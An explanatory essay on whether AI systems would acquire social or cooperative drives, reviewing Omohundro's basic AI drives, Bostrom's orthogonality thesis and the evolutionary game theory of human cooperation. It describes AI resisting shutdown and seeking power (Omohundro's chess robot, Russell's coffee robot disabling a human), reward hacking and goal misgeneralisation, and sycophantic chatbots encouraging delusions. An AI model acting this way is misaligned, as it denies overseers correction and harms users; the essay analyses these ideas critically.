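# Would artificial minds develop cooperative and social drives, as humans did?

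## What is a social drive, and what do writers disagree about?

Humans cooperate with strangers, and over long periods, to a degree that few other animals match. Feelings motivate much of this cooperation. People pity someone in pain, feel guilty after cheating a friend, take pride in a good reputation and want to belong to a group. Biologists explain these feelings as products of evolution. Artificial intelligence (AI) systems, by contrast, are built by engineers who write the code, choose the data and decide which versions to release. Since the 2000s, computer scientists, philosophers and evolutionary theorists have argued over whether such systems would also develop motives like sympathy or guilt, and whether people could rely on those motives if they appeared.

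### Drives, goals and training

A drive is a motive that pushes an agent towards some kind of outcome or action across many situations. Hunger, for example, sends a person to the kitchen at home and to a street stall abroad. A social drive is directed at other agents, like the desire for praise that leads a child to show a parent a drawing. The urge to outrank a rival is also a social drive, even though it isn't friendly. Cooperative drives are social drives that motivate an agent to work with others, such as the gratitude that makes someone return a favour.

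An agent wants a final goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal only because it serves another goal. For a music lover, the concert is a final goal and the ticket is an instrumental one. The difference matters for cooperation because it affects whether an agent keeps cooperating when circumstances change. Suppose one nephew visits a rich aunt out of affection and another visits for the inheritance. They behave alike at first, but if she cuts them both out of her will, only the first still has a reason to visit.

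In selection, variants that are copied more often become more common. Selection is natural when no one chooses which variants are copied, as when bacteria that resist an antibiotic survive and multiply, and artificial when someone does, as when a breeder keeps only the friendliest puppies. Training, by contrast, changes a single system. A learning algorithm adjusts the system's internal numbers in response to feedback, so that a language model, for instance, gets better at predicting the next word of a text. In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, the systems theorist Francis Heylighen (2026) treats training as a faster process similar to selection, in that successful responses become more likely and unsuccessful ones gradually disappear.

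In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error, and a reward function scores what happens. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, by the philosopher David Thorstad (2026), describes designers who wanted a system to stack a red toy brick on a blue one and scored the height of the red brick's top. The system learned to stand the red brick on end instead. A system can also come to seek something other than what the reward function scored. In another of Thorstad's examples, an agent learned to open chests with keys. In a setting full of keys, it then collected keys and ignored the chests, treating a means as something like a final goal.

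In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) set out the orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. A brilliant machine could, for example, care only about counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay. The thesis is about which minds are possible, rather than which ones engineers are likely to build, but it implies that we can't conclude a machine will be kind just because it is very intelligent.

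Heylighen denies that the thesis applies to large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. They learn from human writing and so pick up human values along with human knowledge. He also argues more generally that a mind without values to judge relevance by would get lost, because any real situation offers more combinations of actions and outcomes than a computer could evaluate. Researchers call this difficulty the frame problem. Bostrom could accept the point about human writing, since it concerns how engineers make one kind of system. The argument from the frame problem applies more widely, but it seems to prove less than Heylighen needs. A machine may well need some values to sort the relevant from the irrelevant, but the argument doesn't show that those values would be kind.

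### Omohundro's basic AI drives

The best-known list of motives that machines might have by default does not include sympathy. It comes from *The Basic AI Drives* by the computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2007; published in conference proceedings in 2008). He argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would show certain tendencies "unless explicitly counteracted". In *AGI-08 Talk*, Omohundro (2009) illustrated this argument with a robot whose only goal is to play chess.

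The robot has reason to improve itself, because better algorithms would improve its chess for the rest of its existence. A careless modification could damage its goal, so it also has reason to study its own workings and to write the goal as a utility function, a rule that scores each outcome by how desirable it is. It has reason to make its choices consistent, because inconsistent preferences waste resources. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis, for example, could drive in circles forever. The robot has reason to resist having checkers added to its goal, which would mean less chess, and being switched off, which would mean none. More computing power and money would also help. This reasoning doesn't depend on the robot's ancestry, and Omohundro (2016), in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, applies it to companies, committees and bacteria.

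These "drives" are instrumental goals, so Bostrom, who accepts the underlying idea, dislikes the word. It suggests an inner urge that willpower might resist, and nobody would say a typical person has a drive to file tax returns, even though filing them is useful.

Other agents matter to the chess robot mainly because they own things it could use. In *Rational agents have universal drives*, Omohundro (2013) lists trade, manipulation, theft, domination and murder as ways to get those things. The robot might therefore cooperate for years through trade, but only as a means to get what it needs for chess. Omohundro compares it to a paranoid sociopath fixated on chess, and he recommends giving such systems cooperative goals and making them subject to laws, as human sociopaths are.

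Omohundro notes an exception, which he credits to Carl Shulman. A system in a conflict might add a desire for revenge to its own utility function and show its opponent the change, because a threat works better when the opponent can see that it is sincere. Bostrom describes a peaceful counterpart, in which an agent makes keeping its promises a final goal and lets trading partners verify this. In both cases, the agent adopts a final goal about other agents for purely selfish reasons. But this works only if the other side can inspect the machine's goals and the other side's opinion already matters to the machine.

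### One premise, two conclusions

In Scientific American's *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019), the neuroscientist Anthony Zador and the AI researcher Yann LeCun, then at Facebook, found it reassuring that AI did not evolve. They argue that intelligence helped our primate ancestors gain rank and leave offspring, so people now find it hard to imagine intelligence without ambition. In their view, intelligence is only a means, and AI systems never went through the natural selection that produced the survival instinct and, through it, the impulse to dominate. Among other clever animals, they say, female Asian elephants live in close cooperative groups without clear dominance hierarchies, and female orangutans do not seek dominance at all.

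Bostrom starts from the same fact but draws a much less reassuring conclusion. He quotes the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky on old science-fiction magazine covers, where a giant insect carries off a woman in a torn dress, as though a creature with a wholly different evolutionary history would share human tastes. Bostrom adds that an artificial mind could be even less like us than an alien, because it need not care about any of the things we might expect an alien to care about. An alien would have evolved, so one could guess that it cares about food, injury and offspring. If it belonged to a social species, it might also show loyalty to its group, resent free-riders and worry about its reputation.

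Both arguments have the same form. Humans acquired a certain motive through natural selection, AI did not go through natural selection, so AI will, or may, lack that motive. The conclusion is reassuring if the motive is the urge to dominate and alarming if it is sympathy. A writer who uses the missing evolutionary history to rule out one of these motives has to accept the same reasoning about the other. This also applies to the example of the elephants, since their cooperation is as much an evolved trait as any primate's ambition.

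The premise is also not enough to establish either conclusion by itself, because an effect can have more than one cause. Aeroplanes, for example, can fly even though they did not evolve. To predict that machines will lack a motive, one has to rule out the other ways they could acquire it. This objection is weaker against Bostrom's version than against Zador and LeCun's, because he says only that an artificial mind *need not* have social motives, but that more limited claim also predicts less.

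Power-seeking, at least, can arise in another way. In *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*, a record of the online exchange that followed the article, the computer scientist Stuart Russell described a toy decision problem. A robot earns reward only for fetching coffee. There is a small chance that a human will switch the robot off, and the robot has a button that switches off the human. The plan that earns the most reward includes pressing the button, although the robot has no hatred, ambition or survival instinct.

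Zador replied that the plan is best only because Russell set the problem up that way, and that killing people is a poor way to get coffee where people retaliate. LeCun answered that designers would add safeguard terms to the objective, as carmakers fit brakes. He also argued that instrumental goals influence behaviour less than hardwired ones, since otherwise orangutans would seek to dominate. The orangutan example does not help his case much, because Bostrom expects instrumental reasoning to matter more in agents that plan better. The safeguards are a serious answer, but if people need them, a machine's lack of a survival instinct is not what protects people.

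Russell's example shows that an agent can seek power without an evolved urge to do so, but not how common this would be. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) studied idealised agents with randomly drawn final goals and found some truth in the idea that power is useful for most of them. However, it is often impossible to rank an agent's options by power without already knowing its goals. Prediction is easier for agents with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026) reviews experiments on language models and reaches a similarly limited conclusion, that behaviour resembling self-preservation can be a side effect of competent goal pursuit, without any animal-like drive.

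Thorstad objects that showing something would be useful to an agent doesn't show that the agent would pursue it, let alone to the point of disempowering humanity. Money would serve many of his own goals, he writes, yet he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. That is a fair reply, but what restrains him is mostly social drives, so whether it applies to machines depends on whether they have anything similar. Thorstad offers some evidence that they might, reporting that the language model GPT-4o refused, on moral grounds, to consider infecting people with tumours to speed up cancer research. But a model's answer about what it would do is weak evidence of what would motivate its actions.

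### Would the drives arise, and would they protect anyone?

Little of this dispute is about values. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2025) used language models to break down the reasoning of guests on the Lex Fridman podcast, including 209 conclusions about existential risk from AI. On that topic, the guests differed mainly in their forecasts and their beliefs about causes. LeCun and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy are at opposite ends of the debate, but both treat human extinction as unacceptable.

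Whether machines would develop social drives is a separate question from whether those drives would protect people, though the two are often confused. Machines with social drives might still feel loyalty only to other machines, or behave well only while they need human help.

The most hopeful writers answer yes to both. Waser argued in 2008 that intelligent systems must become ethical because cooperation and trade are useful for almost any goal, and Hall had made a similar argument the year before, as Benson-Tilsen and Soares report in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (2016). Benson-Tilsen and Soares tested the idea in a mathematical model in which an agent can gather resources from separate regions of a universe and picks the plan whose final state it values most. If the agent is indifferent to the region where humans live and can take resources from it without a lasting loss,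 taking them never makes its plan worse and often makes it better, because extra resources never reduce its options. The agent trades and cooperates only while this gains it more than force would. The model is simple, and real regions are not independent of each other, but it shows that the hopeful argument depends on humans always having something to offer or some way to resist. Bostrom gives the same warning about any machine that cooperates for instrumental reasons.

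Bostrom and Omohundro hold that social drives would not arise by default, though people might build them in. Zador and LeCun's case for safety barely depends on whether machines would develop sympathy, because they expect safety to come from well-chosen objectives and, if necessary, from machines that police other machines. Heylighen thinks that language models have no drives of their own but do acquire human values, and that the remaining task is to get them to apply those values intelligently.

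Sycophancy is an awkward case in Heylighen's account. He argues that systems become sycophantic because developers favour those that please users, and chatbots have encouraged some users in delusions and even suicide. He would call this pull towards approval an acquired preference, but it is the closest thing in his account to a social drive, and it harmed those users.

### Three routes to a social drive

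If evolution of the human kind is not available, a machine could come to have social drives through selection, training or deliberate design.

Selection acts on a population of systems when developers, customers or circumstances determine which ones get copied. In *The Selfish Machine*, the philosopher Maarten Boudry (2025) lists three conditions for selection: systems must vary, pass on their traits, and survive or multiply at different rates because of those traits. He accepts that AI meets them. The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks expects competition to breed selfish AI, but Boudry argues that it matters who does the selecting. Dogs also meet the three conditions, yet breeders have made most of them friendly.

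Training can give a system motives that nobody specified in advance, picked up from its data or from whatever earned reward. Here the dog comparison slightly weakens Boudry's argument. He notes that breeders never entirely removed the wolf's traits from dogs. A language model has no wild ancestor, but it learns from text by people, who did evolve, and that text contains their rivalries as well as their sympathy. Heylighen grants that models absorb human values this way, but insists that nothing in their training would induce a desire for power. He does not explain why they would absorb human ethics but not human ambition.

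In deliberate design, people choose a drive and try to write it into the machine's objective. Omohundro's prosocial terms, LeCun's safeguards, and LeCun's 2025 proposal to build in social drives are examples. This route is the most demanding for designers, who must define concern for others precisely enough for a machine to act on it. The example of the red brick standing on end shows how easily that goes wrong.

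All three routes may well shape a single system. A company could design a considerate machine and train it carefully, but if copies later spread without anyone choosing among them, selection would still act on them. In the models in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026), people can influence how AI evolves, but once they lift the restrictions on deployment, natural selection again favours whichever behaviours reproduce best.

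## How did evolution give humans social drives?

Natural selection favours whatever reproduces best, so one might expect it to weed out anyone who gives up food, time or safety for somebody else. *Five Rules for the Evolution of Cooperation* (Nowak, 2006) models this problem in terms of fitness, which is roughly the number of surviving offspring. A cooperator gives up an amount of fitness, c, so that another individual gains an amount, b. A defector gives up nothing but still benefits from cooperators' help. If b is 3 and c is 1, cooperators who each give and receive help once gain 2 overall, while defectors in a population without cooperators gain 0. In any mixed population, however, defectors do better than cooperators, so they multiply until no cooperators are left, which makes the population as a whole worse off.

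Helping can spread only if its benefits reach the helper, or others who carry the helper's genes, more often than they would by chance. Biologists have worked out several ways this can happen, and most of them require a simple condition to be met.

### Helping relatives

A gene that makes its carrier help a sister can spread even if helping leaves the carrier worse off, because the sister may carry the same gene. W. D. Hamilton showed in 1964 that selection can favour such help when rb > c, where r is relatedness, b is the benefit to the relative and c is the cost to the helper. Relatedness is the probability that two individuals share a gene by descent, which is 1/2 for full siblings and 1/8 for first cousins. If the cost is 1 and the benefit is 3, rb is 1.5 for a sibling, so the help can spread, but 0.375 for a cousin, so it can't. The benefit to the cousin would have to exceed 8. J. B.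 S. Haldane had earlier remarked that he would jump into a river for two brothers or eight cousins, the numbers at which gain and loss balance.

Hamilton's rule helps explain some extreme sacrifices. A worker honeybee dies when she uses her barbed sting, but she is defending a hive full of close relatives.

High relatedness isn't always enough for altruism to evolve, however. Akdeniz and van Veelen (2021), in *The evolution of morality and the role of commitment*, describe a complication that biologists noticed only in 1992. If animals stay near their birthplace, their neighbours are relatives, but so are their competitors. When an animal helps a neighbour have more offspring, those extra offspring crowd out the offspring of its other relatives. Altruism can evolve only if relatives help each other more than they compete. When competition is as local as the opportunities to help, the two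 effects cancel and altruism does not evolve, however large the benefit.

Kinship also doesn't explain what is unusual about humans. Relatedness within hunter-gatherer groups is similar to that among chimpanzees or gorillas, as Akdeniz and van Veelen point out, yet people care for others who share no recent ancestor with them.

### Returning favours

In 1971 the biologist Robert Trivers proposed a mechanism that works between strangers and even between species, in which I help you now because you may help me later. Theorists study it with the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. In the simplest version, the donation game, each player decides whether to give up c so that the other gets b. Nowak gives the payoffs as b − c for each player if both cooperate and 0 for each if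 both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets b and the cooperator gets −c. With b = 3 and c = 1, these payoffs are 2, 0, 3 and −1. Defecting always earns 1 more than cooperating, so in a single round a selfish player defects.

Repetition changes this. Suppose that after each round there is a chance w that the same two players meet again. The first round is certain, the second happens with probability w and the third with probability w², so the expected number of rounds is 1 + w + w² + …, which adds up to 1/(1 − w). Suppose also that the partner plays tit-for-tat, which means cooperating in the first round and afterwards copying the other player's last move. Someone who cooperates with this partner throughout earns b − c in every round, or (b − c)/(1 − w) in total. Someone who always defects earns b once and nothing after that. Cooperation pays better when

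(b − c)/(1 − w) > b

Multiplying both sides by 1 − w gives b − c > b − bw, which simplifies to

w > c/b

Cooperation does better than defection only if the chance of another round, w, exceeds the ratio of the cost of cooperating, c, to its benefit, b. With b = 3, c = 1 and w = 0.5, the players can expect two rounds, and lasting cooperation yields 4 while defection yields 3. If w falls to 0.2, cooperation yields only 2.5. A player could also defect once, accept the retaliation and then return to cooperating. At w = 0.5 this yields 3.5, which is still less than 4, and lasting cooperation does better than this strategy under the same condition, when w exceeds c/b.

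The result has limits as a history of human motives. If both players know which round is the last, they have no reason to cooperate in it, so they have no reason to cooperate in the one before, and so on back to the start. Reciprocity also can't easily begin with one individual. A lone tit-for-tat player among defectors loses 1 in the first round with each of them and gains nothing later. With the numbers above, a few reciprocators get ahead only if more than a fifth of their encounters are with each other, because at exactly one fifth the average gain (4 × 1/5) equals the average loss (1 × 4/5). Families are a natural place for such a cluster, so reciprocity may have started with help among kin.

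Tit-for-tat became famous after winning both of the computer tournaments that the political scientist Robert Axelrod ran between strategies. But real creatures make mistakes, and Nowak describes how a single accidental defection can make two tit-for-tat players retaliate against each other for a long time. A more generous version does better by sometimes cooperating after the other player defects, with probability 1 − c/b, or two thirds in the example. Selection can therefore produce forgiveness as well as retaliation. A strategy that repeats its last move after a good result and switches after a bad one is even better at maintaining cooperation once it exists.

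Reciprocity does not require human intelligence. Stevens and Duque (2016) describe an experiment with flycatchers, small birds that attack owls near their nests. In the experiment, 32 pairs had to choose between two neighbours in trouble, one that had helped them before and one that had refused. Thirty pairs helped the neighbour that had helped them, and two stayed at home.

It is less clear whether repetition explains human generosity, because people also help others they don't expect to see again. One explanation is that such encounters were so rare among our ancestors that people never evolved to treat them differently. Akdeniz and van Veelen doubt this, because a selfish player could defect at the first meeting and start cooperating only if the other person turned up again. In the laboratory, people also distinguish quite accurately between games that are likely to continue and games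 that aren't. And even two people who meet daily may get a chance to save or betray each other only once in many years, so the situations that matter most may repeat too rarely to sustain cooperation. Other researchers have suggested that subjects in such experiments are confused about the rules. That seems a poor explanation of the simplest experiments, in which people just choose how much money they and someone else will get, and a sizeable share still give some away.

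### Reputation, partners, punishment and groups

Someone who does a favour can also be helped in return by a third person who saw it or heard about it. Nowak compares direct reciprocity to barter and this indirect reciprocity to money, with reputation as the currency. Indirect reciprocity can support cooperation only if the probability q of knowing someone's reputation exceeds c/b, so with the same numbers people would need to know the record of more than a third of those they might help. People spread that knowledge through gossip, which requires language. Some animals show simple forms of indirect reciprocity, but apparently only humans have the full version. Nowak and Sigmund (2005), in *Evolution of indirect reciprocity*, argue that indirect reciprocity leads to moral judgement as well as reputation.

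A community also needs a rule for deciding who gets a good reputation. Pacheco, Santos and Chalub (2006), in *Stern-Judging*, simulated competition between such rules, and a simple one won. Under this rule, people earn a good reputation by helping those in good standing or refusing to help those in bad standing, and a bad reputation by doing the opposite. The rule lets people recover quickly from a bad reputation, but it also penalizes kindness to outcasts. Someone living under it would gain from caring about others' opinions, which is one plausible origin of pride and shame.

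Reputation matters even more when people can choose whom to work with, since a known cheat then loses partners as well as favours. Partner choice also makes people compete to be generous, because even a decent hunting companion can lose partners to someone known to be a better one.

People will often punish someone who has broken a norm, even when they lose something by doing it. This can increase cooperation, but Nowak insists that it doesn't explain cooperation by itself. Everyone else benefits from the punishment without bearing the loss, so people are tempted to leave it to others. Models of punishment therefore rely on some other mechanism, such as reputation or competition between groups. *Evolution of Strong Reciprocity* (2000) presents a model in which people who reciprocate at their own expense could invade a population of people who don't, and then persist beside them. In one simulation,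 about 20 per cent of the population remained non-reciprocators. The behaviour that spreads in the model supports cooperation but is "more punishing than kind".

Cooperation can also evolve when individuals deal only with a few fixed neighbours, because cooperators can form clusters in which they mostly help each other. According to Nowak, this happens when b/c exceeds the average number of neighbours. If b = 3 and c = 1, individuals must have fewer than three neighbours on average.

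Group selection is much more disputed. In Nowak's model, individuals help members of their own group, groups that grow large enough split in two, and each split eliminates another group. Defectors outbreed cooperators within every mixed group, but groups of cooperators grow and split faster. If selection is weak and splits are rare, cooperation can evolve when b/c exceeds 1 + n/m, where n is the maximum size of a group and m is the number of groups. Cooperation therefore evolves more easily in many small groups than in a few large ones. The mathematics is sound, but biologists disagree about how often real populations fit the model. Migration makes groups more alike, which weakens selection between them, and competition between neighbouring groups can cancel the advantage of cooperating, much as competition between relatives can.

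Culture may have helped, because people copy the habits of those around them and enforce local norms. Groups can then differ much more in behaviour than in genes, which can strengthen selection between groups. Akdeniz and van Veelen treat this as one of the few theories that identify something specifically human. It may explain how norms that require personal sacrifice spread, but people can follow a norm only out of fear of their neighbours, without feeling sympathy.

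### Why feelings and not only calculation?

The explanations so far show when helping is advantageous, but not why people feel anything, since a creature might simply work out when to help and when to cheat.

The reason a motive evolved can differ from what the motive aims at. Hunger evolved because eating kept our ancestors alive, but a hungry person wants food and may not be thinking about survival. Social motives work the same way. Prospect's *Virtue is a grace* gives the example of vampire bats, which feed their neighbours for reasons that are ultimately selfish. Those reasons explain why the habit spread, but we can't infer from them what a bat wants while it is feeding a neighbour. A mother's love may have evolved because it helped to pass on her genes, but she wants her child to be well for the child's own sake.

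Part of the reason for this arrangement is probably that nobody could have calculated how each action would affect the number of their descendants. A feeling that responds to simple cues, such as a crying child or a friend's angry face, is faster and usually good enough. The economist Robert Frank gave another reason in his 1988 book *Passions Within Reason*. In *Robert Frank’s Passions Within Reason*, Collins (2012) summarises Frank's argument that emotions commit people to actions they would reject if they coolly calculated the consequences. Guilt stops people from cheating when they would gain by it, and anger makes them punish a cheat even when they lose more by doing so than they recover.

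Selection can favour an emotion that makes people act against their own interest, and a trust game that Akdeniz and van Veelen analyse shows how. One player, the trustor, has 3 euros and can keep them or send them to the other, the trustee. If he sends them, they double to 6, and the trustee decides whether to return 0, 2, 4 or all 6. A selfish trustee would return nothing. The trustor can predict this, so he keeps his money, and they end up with 3 and 0. Now suppose the trustee would feel so bad about betraying the trustor that she would return 4, and the trustor knows this. He sends the money and ends up with 4 euros, and she ends up with 2.

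Returning the 4 euros costs the trustee money, but she got the chance to do so because she is the kind of person who returns them. If she could switch off her guilt as soon as the money arrived, the trustor would have no reason to send it. Guilt therefore works best if it feels like a conviction rather than a bargaining tactic, because people find a tactic easier to drop. Bostrom's agent that makes promise-keeping a final goal to win trading partners would be binding itself in the same way deliberately, whereas selection could have produced guilt in humans without anyone planning it.

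Anger has a similar effect in the ultimatum game. A proposer suggests how to divide 4 euros, and the responder can accept the division or reject it, in which case neither gets anything. A responder who cares only about money accepts 1 euro, so the proposer offers no more than that. A responder who is known to angrily reject any offer below 2 euros gets 2. Her temper gets her a larger share of the same total, but proposers who could choose would rather deal with someone milder. People do reject unfair offers, unlike chimpanzees, and they reject fewer when a computer made the offer, which suggests that they are reacting to the person as much as to the sum.

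Akdeniz and van Veelen think commitment explains human morality better than population structure or repeated interaction does, because neither differs much between humans and other primates. Humans make a living by planning ahead and working together, so they often depend on what someone else will do later. The theory also explains why we care whether people are sincere, and why we tend to ask whether a friend would have done the same for us.

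Frank's account is vulnerable to faking. Once people trust those who seem committed, someone who only seems committed can take the money and keep it. Akdeniz and van Veelen set this problem aside and argue that evolution must have solved it somehow, because people do return money and reject unfair offers. That is reasonable up to a point, but it assumes that these behaviours are commitments. Ross and Dumouchel (2004), in *Emotions as Strategic Signals*, go further by rejecting the game theory behind Frank's account and asking how much of the account can survive without it. However this debate is settled, what a feeling evolved for is distinct from what it aims at, so guilt could have evolved through kinship or reputation and still be a sincere motive.

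### Cheating, status, revenge and war

The same processes also produced much less pleasant motives. Where cooperators are common, undetected cheats do well, so selection favours skill in both deceiving others and detecting deception. And if people choose partners by reputation, everyone has a reason to want a better reputation than others, which is close to wanting to outrank them. People can compete for status even by giving gifts.

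Commitment can also take the form of revenge. Frank opens his book with the Hatfields' massacre of members of an enemy family, the McCoys, which did the killers no good. A reputation for vengeance can deter attacks, but once an attack has happened, taking revenge leaves the avenger worse off without undoing it. Two vengeful families can keep retaliating for years, much like two tit-for-tat players after one defects by mistake.

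Generosity towards one's own group may have evolved together with hostility towards outsiders, a combination called parochial altruism. *The Coevolution of Parochial Altruism and War* (Jung-Kyoo Choi and Samuel Bowles, 2007) cites an experiment in Papua New Guinea in which people could pay to punish someone who had been ungenerous to a third person. They punished more heavily when the offender came from another language group and the victim from their own. Kinship can't explain the giving in this experiment, because a gift cost the giver exactly as much as it brought the receiver. Such a gift wouldn't satisfy Hamilton's rule even between identical twins, whose relatedness is 1.

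Altruism and hostility to outsiders both seem to be disadvantages in evolution, because altruists give something up to help others and people who are hostile to outsiders miss out on trade and help. Choi and Bowles built a simulation to test whether the two could still have spread together. Each individual carries two genes, one that makes it altruistic or not and one that makes it parochial (hostile to outsiders) or tolerant, which gives four types. A commentary that Bownds (2007) quotes calls them generous warriors (parochial altruists), philanthropists (tolerant altruists), bullies (parochial and selfish) and traders (tolerant and selfish). Only the generous warriors fight, because the bullies won't risk their lives for the group.

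*Algorithm Structure for the Coevolution of Parochial Altruism and War* (Choi and Bowles, 2007) describes a simulation that starts with 20 groups of 26 traders each and runs for 50,000 generations. In every generation, each group meets another. The probability that the meeting is peaceful is the product of the two groups' shares of tolerant members. At a peaceful meeting, tolerant individuals gain from each tolerant member of the other group. A hostile meeting turns into war with a probability equal to the difference between the two groups' shares of warriors, since evenly matched groups tend to avoid a fight.

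Suppose 60 per cent of one group and 40 per cent of the other are warriors. If the groups' meeting is hostile, there is a 20 per cent chance of war. The stronger group then has a 60 per cent chance of winning, and otherwise the war is a draw. In either case, an average of 14 per cent of the warriors on both sides die. If the stronger group wins, half of the losing group's survivors also die, and the winners' children replace the dead.

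Altruists then contribute to a common good within their group. Each contribution lowers the contributor's payoff by 0.01 and produces 0.02, which is shared among the group's 26 members, so the contributor gets back less than 0.001. Individuals reproduce in proportion to their payoffs, a few genes mutate, and a quarter of each group migrates.

The simulated population spent most of its time in one of two states. In the peaceful state, most individuals were traders, about 4 per cent were generous warriors and 24 per cent of meetings were hostile. In the warlike state, two thirds were generous warriors and three quarters of meetings were hostile. Neither altruism nor hostility to outsiders did well without the other. Each warrior would have had more offspring as another type, even allowing for the greater risk that its group would lose. Warriors spread because the groups they defeated usually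 had fewer warriors, so the gains from victory went mostly to other warriors. According to the commentary in Bownds, wars in only 10 to 20 per cent of encounters were enough for this to happen, and in the warlike state they killed 3.6 per cent of the population per generation, less than a third of the rate Choi and Bowles take from archaeological and ethnographic estimates.

This makes it plausible that war helped altruism to evolve, but it doesn't show that altruism needed war. The model leaves out reputation and repeated dealings between individuals, and people pair up at random within their groups, so it excludes most of the peaceful ways cooperation could evolve. Choi and Bowles call the setting unfavourable to altruism. Larger groups or more migration also weaken the effect, because they make the groups more alike. *War and the evolution of belligerence and bravery* (Khan, 2008) reports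 another model, which separates men's readiness to attack from their courage in battle and treats war as a way to seize resources that increase reproduction.

Choi and Bowles are cautious about applying their work to people today. They know of no evidence that the two genes exist, and they note that teaching and experience can redirect or even override parochial feelings. Still, nothing in the theory of how human generosity evolved implies that generosity should extend to everyone.

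### What the human case depended on

The different routes to cooperation don't all need the same circumstances, but together they relied on a few features of ancestral life:

- Repeated contact. People met the same partners often enough for a favour, or a betrayal, to come back to them.
- Comparable power. Each side had something to offer and could withhold it or hit back. If the defector's partner in the earlier example had been forced to go on cooperating, defection would have earned 6 and cooperation only 4.
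- Kinship. Early humans lived among relatives, who gained from each other's survival and could supply the first clusters of cooperators.
- Visible reputation. Neighbours saw what people did and talked about it, so cheats had trouble finding new victims.
- Slow reproduction. A successful cheat could leave only a few more children than an honest neighbour, and only over decades, while anger and gossip worked within days. In Choi and Bowles's simulation, even the abrupt shifts between peace and war could take almost 200 generations, or about 5,000 years.

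## Would competition make artificial minds cooperate with people?

Artificial minds that competed with one another might also meet the same partners repeatedly, build reputations and face rivals as strong as themselves. Several writers have concluded that such minds would come to treat people well, even if nobody designed them to. The computer scientist J. Storrs Hall gave an early version of this argument in a talk.

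### Hall's moral ladder

Hall notes that technology already evolves. Engineers copy the designs that work better and drop the others, so petrol engines followed steam engines and jets followed petrol engines. While people choose the designs, they select machines mainly for how well they work. Hall expects this to change once AIs help to design new technology, because an AI that wants its own ideas to reach the next generation will have an advantage over one that defers to human preferences. He predicts strong selection for self-interest among machines, and he thinks people should accept this and plan for it.

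Hall is hopeful anyway because of Axelrod's experiments. Programs that scored well in the prisoner's dilemma made up more of the next generation, and over time the population came to cooperate. Hall says the strategy that spreads is often slightly nicer than the population around it. As it spreads, the population becomes nicer on average, and then an even nicer strategy can do well. He calls this the moral ladder. The order matters because the nice strategies from the later stages would "get eaten alive" among the cheats of the early ones.

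A nicer strategy spreads because its followers find each other and cooperate, while the rest keep cheating one another. With the numbers in the previous section, reciprocators got ahead only if more than a fifth of their encounters were with other reciprocators. Hall thinks AIs could reach that point faster than animals did. An AI can read, so its designers could explain the ladder to it, and it would know to look for like-minded partners without having to learn this from experience. It could also publish the source code of its utility function, so that others could see what it wants and decide whether to trust it, without it having to reveal anything it knows.

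Hall also looked for evolutionary invariants, traits that would persist in machines even under strong competition between them and that would make the machines behave better. Sotala and Yampolskiy (2015), in *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk*, list his five candidates: self-interest, long planning horizons, knowledge, an understanding of evolutionary ethics and guaranteed honesty. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can match people at most kinds of task.)

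Hall includes self-interest because a community can't easily punish or reward a creature that doesn't care what happens to itself. Long planning horizons encourage cooperation because a machine that cares about distant future interactions has more to lose if a partner retaliates. Knowledge is useful for almost any goal, so a machine will keep seeking more of it, and some of that knowledge would be about how the moral ladder works. The published utility function is meant to guarantee honesty.

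Most of these traits would serve a swindler equally well, since swindlers also plan ahead, learn about the world and understand why people trust each other. Hall's argument therefore depends mostly on honesty, the hardest trait on the list to guarantee. Publishing a utility function is evidence of honesty only if others can understand the function and check that the machine acts on it. A language model has no separate utility function to publish, because whatever motives it has lie somewhere in billions of learned numbers.

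### From intelligence to morality

The AI researcher Mark Waser argues, partly from game theory, that intelligent systems must become ethical, according to Sotala and Yampolskiy. In the blog post *Waser's 3 Goals of Morality*, he reasons that a rational community punishes anyone who behaves unethically, if only by withholding help, so an intelligent system would decide to be ethical in order to get help, avoid interference and achieve its own goals. He calls cooperation and ethics "stable attractors", meaning that evolution and history tend to settle on them, but says that submitting to slavery is not one.

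He later proposed a principle of rational universal benevolence, under which the moral course is to cooperate while letting everyone freely pursue their own goals. Machines could form goals of their own beyond human welfare, as long as they didn't force anyone into a life they would object to.

In Waser's argument, a mind would behave well because it needs help and fears interference. A mind that needed no help from people and had no interference to fear would have neither reason to do so.

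András Kornai, a computational linguist, looks for a reason that doesn't depend on such incentives. Even a superintelligence can't square the circle with ruler and compass, because mathematicians have proved that nobody can. Kornai (2014), in *Bounding the impact of AGI*, hopes to bind machines to ethics in the same way, using an argument that the philosopher Alan Gewirth published in 1978. In outline, it goes like this:

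1. An agent that acts for a purpose regards that purpose as worth pursuing.
2. It can't pursue any purpose without some freedom and well-being, so it must regard these as necessary.
3. It must therefore claim a right to them.
4. Its ground for this claim is simply that it is an agent with purposes.
5. Other agents with purposes have the same ground, so it would contradict itself if it denied them the same right.

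Gewirth's conclusion, which he called the principle of generic consistency, requires agents to respect other agents' rights to freedom and well-being as well as their own. Any AGI would have purposes and be able to reason, so if the argument is valid, every AGI that reasons correctly must accept the principle. Kornai wants to turn the argument into a formally verified proof. According to Sotala and Yampolskiy, he also suggests that AGIs that ignored the principle would lose out to those that respected it.

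The third step looks doubtful. Omohundro's chess robot needs to stay switched on and may fight for this, but it can do so without believing that anyone owes it this. Kornai himself raises other difficulties. Machines might not recognise people as agents whom the principle protects, since people so often ignore the principle themselves. Agents can also live with a contradiction, as people constantly do, and a proof is only as reliable as the logic behind it. He also grants that machines might think it morally best to remove all of humanity except one family, like Noah's, and start again.

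Kornai (2025) later applied the argument to language models in slides from a talk, *Ultrafinitism and epistemic limitations*. Kornai says it wouldn't be hard to turn these models into "players" that set their own goals, and that a system which declares itself a player submits to Gewirth's principle. Such a declaration might logically commit the system to the principle, but the system could still break that commitment, as people sometimes break theirs.

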